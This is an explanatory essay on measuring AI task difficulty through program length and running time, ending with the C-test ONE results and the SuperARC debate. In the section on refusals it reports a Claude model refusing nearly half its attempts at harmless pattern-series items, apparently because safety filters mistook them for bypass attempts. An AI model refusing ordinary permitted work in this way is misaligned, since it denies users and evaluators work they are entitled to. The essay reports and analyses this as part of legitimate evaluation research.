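The original C-test used Kt, which includes running time, and Hernández-Orallo carries the idea over to interactive tasks:

h(μ) = the smallest L(π) + log S(π, μ), over all acceptable policies π

S(π, μ) is the expected number of computational steps the policy takes during the task. Suppose a brute-force chess player is 600 bits long and needs 2^400 steps, roughly Claude Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games. Its length alone gives a difficulty of at most 600, and adding the base-2 logarithm of its steps gives 1,000. When time counts, a task with only a few rules can be very difficult, and the 2013 theorem no longer applies.

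The new difficulty value can still come from a player that would never finish a game. A program that needs only a million steps adds about 20 bits for time, so it gives a lower value only if it is shorter than 980 bits. A practical chess program is likely to be much longer, so the brute-force player would still determine the difficulty. This is consistent with universal search, which would find the short, slow player long before the long, fast one.

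Counting running time also solves the problem of the general search program, provided the number of attempts is finite. Suppose a task has a 150-bit policy that takes 2^10 steps per attempt, so its value is 160. Universal search needs about 2^160 steps to find it. Spread over 2^10 attempts, that is 2^150 steps each, so a 100-bit search program has a value of 250. The search program's value falls below the policy's only after more than 2^100 attempts. With unlimited attempts, the search time disappears from the average, and the time term no longer helps, as Hernández-Orallo points out.

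When difficulty counts the solver's steps, the area under the response curve may no longer be finite. Suppose a puzzle comes in larger and larger sizes, and no method is much faster than exhaustive search. One short solver works for every size, but it needs more and more steps, so the difficulty keeps growing. The solver's curve may therefore never fall to zero and stay there, in which case the tester again needs shrinking weights or a maximum difficulty.

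A limit on the number of steps restores the result. If the test allows a million steps, an acceptable agent of 100 bits has a value of at most 120, so it fails every task with a difficulty above 120. The limit also rules out the brute-force chess player, so the difficulty of chess is now set by the simplest player that can finish in time. The choice of limit therefore matters as much as the choice of ε.

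Hernández-Orallo suggests that one could instead include running time in the criteria for an acceptable solution. Drawing solutions first would then no longer work, because the chance of drawing a policy would depend on the task. He adds in the technical report that penalising agents for computation would conflict with judging them by their behaviour alone, although slow agents do worse in some tasks anyway.

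### The cost of checking a solution

Finding a policy also involves checking it. To check a program for a letter series, one runs it and compares the output. In a game of chance, a good policy can lose and a bad one can win, so one has to try each policy repeatedly. In *Stochastic Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo adds this to the difficulty:

h(μ) = the smallest L(π) + log S(π, μ) + log B(π, μ), over all policies π

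B is the number of attempts needed to verify, with a chosen level of confidence, that the policy's average is above the threshold. He estimates it from the normal distribution:

B = z² × variance / (average result − threshold)²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Return to the policies of 12 and 20 bits, with a threshold of 0.9, and suppose that each attempt ends in either 0 or 1. The 12-bit policy averages 0.93, only 0.03 above the threshold, and takes about 278 attempts to verify, or 8.1 bits. The 20-bit policy averages 0.97 and takes about 23, or 4.5 bits. If both run for the same number of steps, the shorter policy still has the lower total, 20.1 against 24.5. But if its average were 0.901, it would take about 343,000 attempts, or 18.4 bits, and the longer policy would determine the difficulty. (Hernández-Orallo's procedure starts with two made-up results, a 0 and a 1, to keep it from stopping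 too early. These figures leave them out.)

Hernández-Orallo builds the check into a modified universal search and proves that the search ends if some policy achieves the best possible average and the searcher knows that average. The search tests so many policies that a bad one will sometimes pass by luck, so he adds further attempts to confirm any policy that passes. Bad policies just below the threshold are a greater problem. In his example, the threshold is 0.5, a single good policy averages 0.55 and many bad ones average 0.499999. The searcher would need a huge number of attempts to reject each bad policy, but the formula includes only the attempts spent on the good one.

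## From difficulty to ability: later evaluation work and C-test ONE

In a 2016 review of AI evaluation, Hernández-Orallo described most testing as task-oriented: the tester picks some tasks and reports how well a system does on them. A chess program's rating, for example, predicts its results against other chess players and very little else. He contrasted this with ability-oriented evaluation, in which the tester uses the results to estimate a more general property of the system, such as its skill at finding patterns, and expects the estimate to predict results on tasks outside the test. A difficulty scale makes such predictions possible. If an agent's response curve falls steadily from easy tasks to hard ones, a tester who knows the difficulty of a new task can read the agent's likely success from the curve.

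The prediction is only as general as the tasks behind the curve. A program written for letter series has a response curve too, but the curve is no guide to how the program would do in a maze. In his 2017 book, *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo proposed a measure called policy-general intelligence, which spreads the weight at each difficulty evenly over solutions rather than tasks. Suppose a level has 100 tasks and ten solutions, and one solution works for 91 of the tasks while each of the others works for one. An agent that has only the popular solution gets 91% if every task counts equally, but 10% if every solution does. A high score therefore requires many different solutions. (The tester still has to decide when two solutions are different, since two programs can have different code and behave identically.)

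### Difficulty from test-takers and from rubrics

Psychologists' standard method for estimating difficulty from results, item response theory, starts with a table of who answered which question correctly and estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

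A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a person two units above it has an 88% chance. A common extension of this model also estimates how sharply each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

The method needs no theory of what makes a question hard, so it works for history questions as well as for series. But if every test-taker fails an item, the results cannot show whether it is slightly too hard for them or far beyond them. Some psychometricians also dispute the units, arguing that stretching or squeezing the scale in any way that preserves the order of the abilities gives an equally valid model. If so, it is meaningless to say that one test-taker has twice the ability of another.

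In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues use rubrics to rate what each question demands. The resulting levels of demand and ability do not depend on a particular group of test-takers. They use the demand levels to predict success on new questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, and report that the predictions are good. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same family of 18 rubrics and has the language model GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial navigation and knowledge of natural science.

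Raters can apply a rubric to a question about tax law, for which nobody knows the shortest program, and the rubric gives separate scores for abilities that a C-test would merge into one number. However, the levels are categories that somebody wrote, and the ratings depend on how well the rater understands the question, so a rater that cannot solve a problem may miss what makes it hard.

### A language model as the reference machine

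Hernández-Orallo returned to computed difficulty in October 2026 with C-test ONE, which replaces the minimal processor of the 1990s with a language model. A program for the days of the week would have had to spell out every name on the old processor, but a language model can produce the names without being given them, and it can follow a rule written in English.

The length of a rule in words or characters is a poor measure of its information, so Hernández-Orallo uses probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a token with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, because 2^(−3) is 1/8. The cost of a phrase is the sum over its tokens. Predictable phrases are cheap and surprising ones expensive. The difficulty of a series is then

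the smallest value of c(hint | visible terms) + log(tokens), over all hints that lead the model to the right continuation

Here c is the number of bits needed to give the hint to a model that has already read the visible terms, and the second part is the binary logarithm of the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning. The formula is Levin's Kt with hints in place of programs. If the model needs no hint, the first part is zero. For example, the series 1, 2, 3 has a difficulty of 9 bits, all from the tokens.

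The words "given the visible terms" connect the new test with the 2015 paper. A rule that generates the whole series describes the task, while a hint contains only what a solver still lacks after looking at the terms. For example, if a series opens with the planets, its hint doesn't need to mention them. Hernández-Orallo says explicitly that the test adopts the solution-based view, even though it still consists of series, and he suggests small games as a next step.

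### One item from rule to difficulty

Hernández-Orallo's software creates an item by giving a theme to a mid-sized model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and asking for a series that combines a set number of retrievals (things to remember) and transformations (things to do to them). For the theme of Michelin star levels, with three retrievals and no transformations, Gemini proposed a series that rotates through the star levels, the basic tastes and the days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, and so on.

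The next step checks whether the rule determines the series. Gemini receives the rule alone, in a fresh context, and writes the series three times. At least two versions must agree, and a second round must give the same result. The Michelin series passed with all 70 terms.

Gemini then writes rival rules, which fit the visible terms but continue differently, and the software adds mechanical ones, such as repeating the visible terms from the start. The reference machine, a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-14B, supplies the costs. It gave the cheapest wording of the intended rule a cost of 131.5 bits. A rival is too close if it costs at most 20.6 bits more, which is the price of the cheapest phrase for adding an exception. With five terms visible, simply repeating them costs 138.9 bits, so five terms are not enough. With 13 visible, the cheapest rival costs 165.0 bits, and the item counts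 as unquestionable. (These costs ignore the visible terms. Otherwise "repeat the input" would cost almost nothing, and no item could ever pass.)

The result is less secure than these figures suggest. The only tastes among the 13 terms are sweet, sour, salty and bitter. One of Gemini's rivals treated those four as the full list, which makes the next term sweet instead of umami, but its wording took too many bits to block the item. Yet inserting the word "four" turns the intended rule into this rival, and one common word is unlikely to add 20 bits. The software collects several wordings of the intended rule and keeps the one that takes the fewest bits, but it doesn't do this for each rival. Hernández-Orallo found that using fewer of Gemini's rivals would hardly change any verdicts, because the mechanical rivals do most of the blocking, but this doesn't rule out wordings of the rivals that matter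 that take fewer bits.

The last step, certification, establishes the difficulty. Qwen3-14B saw the 13 terms and tried to produce the next 20 with different hints:

| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 5,820 | failed |
| basic tastes | 30.8 | 3,723 | failed |
| 5 basic tastes | 31.6 | 1,184 | succeeded |
| The 5 basic tastes | 39.5 | 3,136 | succeeded |

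The smallest successful hint is 31.6 bits, and the logarithm of 1,184 adds 10.2, for a difficulty of 41.8. Without the number 5, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after "bitter". Twelve other models then made three attempts each at the next five terms and got 14 of the 36 attempts right. Their most common mistake was also to go back to "sweet".

Qwen3-14B could not solve this item unaided, but it could certify it, because following a hint is easier than finding the rule. A weak model can therefore grade questions for stronger ones. This method also avoids going through the trillions of programs that made the old enumeration take so much computation. Hernández-Orallo estimates that a set of 100 valid items, graded on three reference machines, would take about 130 hours on one modest graphics processor and $140 of calls to Gemini.

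### How well difficulty predicted success

Of 151 items, 107 turned out to be valid. Qwen3-14B found 71 of these unquestionable and certified 51. Success fell as difficulty rose:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

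The rank correlation between difficulty and success over the twelve models was −0.79, where −1 would mean that the harder of two items always had the lower success rate. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule, a measure that requires no theory, gave −0.68. The advantage of difficulty over character count was larger with another reference machine, Phi-4-reasoning (−0.72 against −0.36), though on a smaller set of items.

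Running time contributed very little. The hint term alone gives −0.78, and Hernández-Orallo concedes that leaving out time would be justified for these items. No certification run could use more than 12,000 tokens, so time could add at most 13.6 bits. The results support measuring what a solver still needs to know, but they do not yet show that Kt is better than a measure without time.

A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is one half. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, has an ability of about 160 bits, compared with 143 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate is about 80% at 100 bits and 20% at 220. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies item response theory to results on many benchmarks. The correlation between ability and index score is 0.87 (0.76 by rank), so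 the test seems to measure more than skill at series problems. With ten models, however, the 95% interval for the 0.87 correlation runs from 0.53 to 0.97, and models that differ this much in strength would probably rank in a similar order on many tests.

The choice of reference machine affected the ranking of the twelve models less than the theory might suggest. Rankings based on Qwen3-14B, the smaller Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning were almost identical, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The difficulty of individual items varied much more. One series, which begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, takes the first three letters of each month's name spelled backwards and adds a number. The hint "Month names reversed" was enough for Qwen3-14B, which gave a difficulty of 50 bits. The other two machines needed the whole rule, which gave difficulties of 114 and 128 bits.

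Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo compares this to converting from kelvin to rankine, two temperature scales with the same zero, and sees it as evidence that one ability can meaningfully be called twice another. The fit is good, but the result weakens the link with search. Each extra bit is supposed to double the search effort, yet 100 doublings under Qwen3-14B correspond to about 146 under Qwen3-8B, so the effort always depends on the model guiding the search.

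### The hardest items

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a supra-intelligence window, in which the test could still measure stronger models. It contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27% of its attempts on them right and solved two of the ten on most attempts. The 95% interval for the 27% runs from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate in this range could be well above one third. Of the three machines, only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten, so neither of the others confirms their difficulty.

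One of them, at 303 bits, pairs each snooker ball with a number. To get the number, one multiplies the term's position by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. Qwen3-14B succeeded only when given the complete rule. None of the twelve models got the item right in 36 attempts, although nearly all continued the colours correctly. The item is hard, but its rule is so arbitrary that solving it might show a great capacity for search more than skill at finding the kinds of pattern that occur outside tests.

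Every difficulty in C-test ONE is an upper bound, because the software may never try the working hint with the fewest bits. For the series of months, it did not try "Months reversed", which would probably have worked and needed 1.5 fewer bits than the hint it selected. The errors can be much larger for the hardest items. Two of the ten hardest, at 237 and 242 bits, have hints that spell out lists such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two on 78% and 61% of attempts. Better hints would lower both difficulties and might leave eight items in the window.

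Three of the 51 certified items have a simpler reading than the intended one, a fault that the search for rivals should prevent. One numbers the words of "Mary had a little lamb" and starts again after "lamb", but the models carried on with the rhyme. Another uses only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the visible numbers are all below 10, so nobody could guess this rule from them. Hernández-Orallo found these items after the models had taken the test and kept them in the results. Without them, the correlation would have been −0.84.

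### Refusals and cultural knowledge

The scores count refusals and unfinished replies as failures. Claude Fable 5.1 at first refused 100 of its 213 attempts at the 71 unquestionable items. Hernández-Orallo guesses that safety filters misclassify cryptic series as attempts to bypass them. Because of the refusals, he used versions of three Claude models that pass a refused question to another model. That other model supplied roughly two fifths of the replies attributed to Fable 5.1, so the resulting ability reflects a combination of models and is a poor estimate of Fable 5.1's own.

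Refusals also cluster on the hard items. The items that the original Claude models refused at least once had a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 for the rest. Such failures could make difficulty look more predictive than it is, but the correlation stayed at −0.79 when Hernández-Orallo left out the remaining non-answers of the three Claude versions.

The test also relies heavily on knowledge of English-language culture, including British peerage ranks, nursery rhymes and the order in which the US states joined the union. A model trained mainly on another language could score lower without being worse at finding patterns. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the bias and proposes versions with other languages and reference machines. The close agreement between his three machines is not evidence against the bias, since all three scored hints in English for the same English items.

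### The case for culture-free sequences

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (Nature Communications, 2026), want to keep such knowledge out of the test altogether. In their main test, a language model is given short strings of zeros and ones and has to produce a formula that reproduces each one. Scores rose considerably when they included familiar integer sequences. They attribute the rise to formulas memorised in training, and argue that binary strings are less likely to have appeared in the training data and so measure a model's ability to find a rule more fairly.

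Their score runs from 0 to 1. A correct formula can earn full credit if it compresses the string, at most 0.1 if it lists the positions of the 1s, and at most 0.01 if it copies the string. ChatGPT-4.5 had the best result of any language model, 0.042, because it listed positions every time. Newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero because all their formulas were wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this as a decline in basic reasoning. But a failed attempt at compression scores lower than a copy of the string, so the ranking also depends on which kind of formula a model attempts.

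Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC has a fixed stock of mostly binary sequences, does nothing to exclude rival continuations and treats shared culture as contamination. He adds that it is unsurprising that models mostly print the sequence in such a narrow setting. His claim that the stock is fixed is disputable, since Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that testers can easily generate new problems. Rival continuations matter for their separate next-digit test, but much less for the main score, which checks only whether a formula reproduces the string.

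His remark about printing is harder to answer. In an ordinary programming language, a program that just prints a short binary string may be close to the shortest description of it. If so, a test based on compression should not treat printing the string as a failure to understand it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate complexity from a table of very small programs, and some of these strings do have compact rules under that measure. Their sequences may be free of human culture, but what counts as a simple rule still depends on the choice of reference machine, which matters most for short strings.
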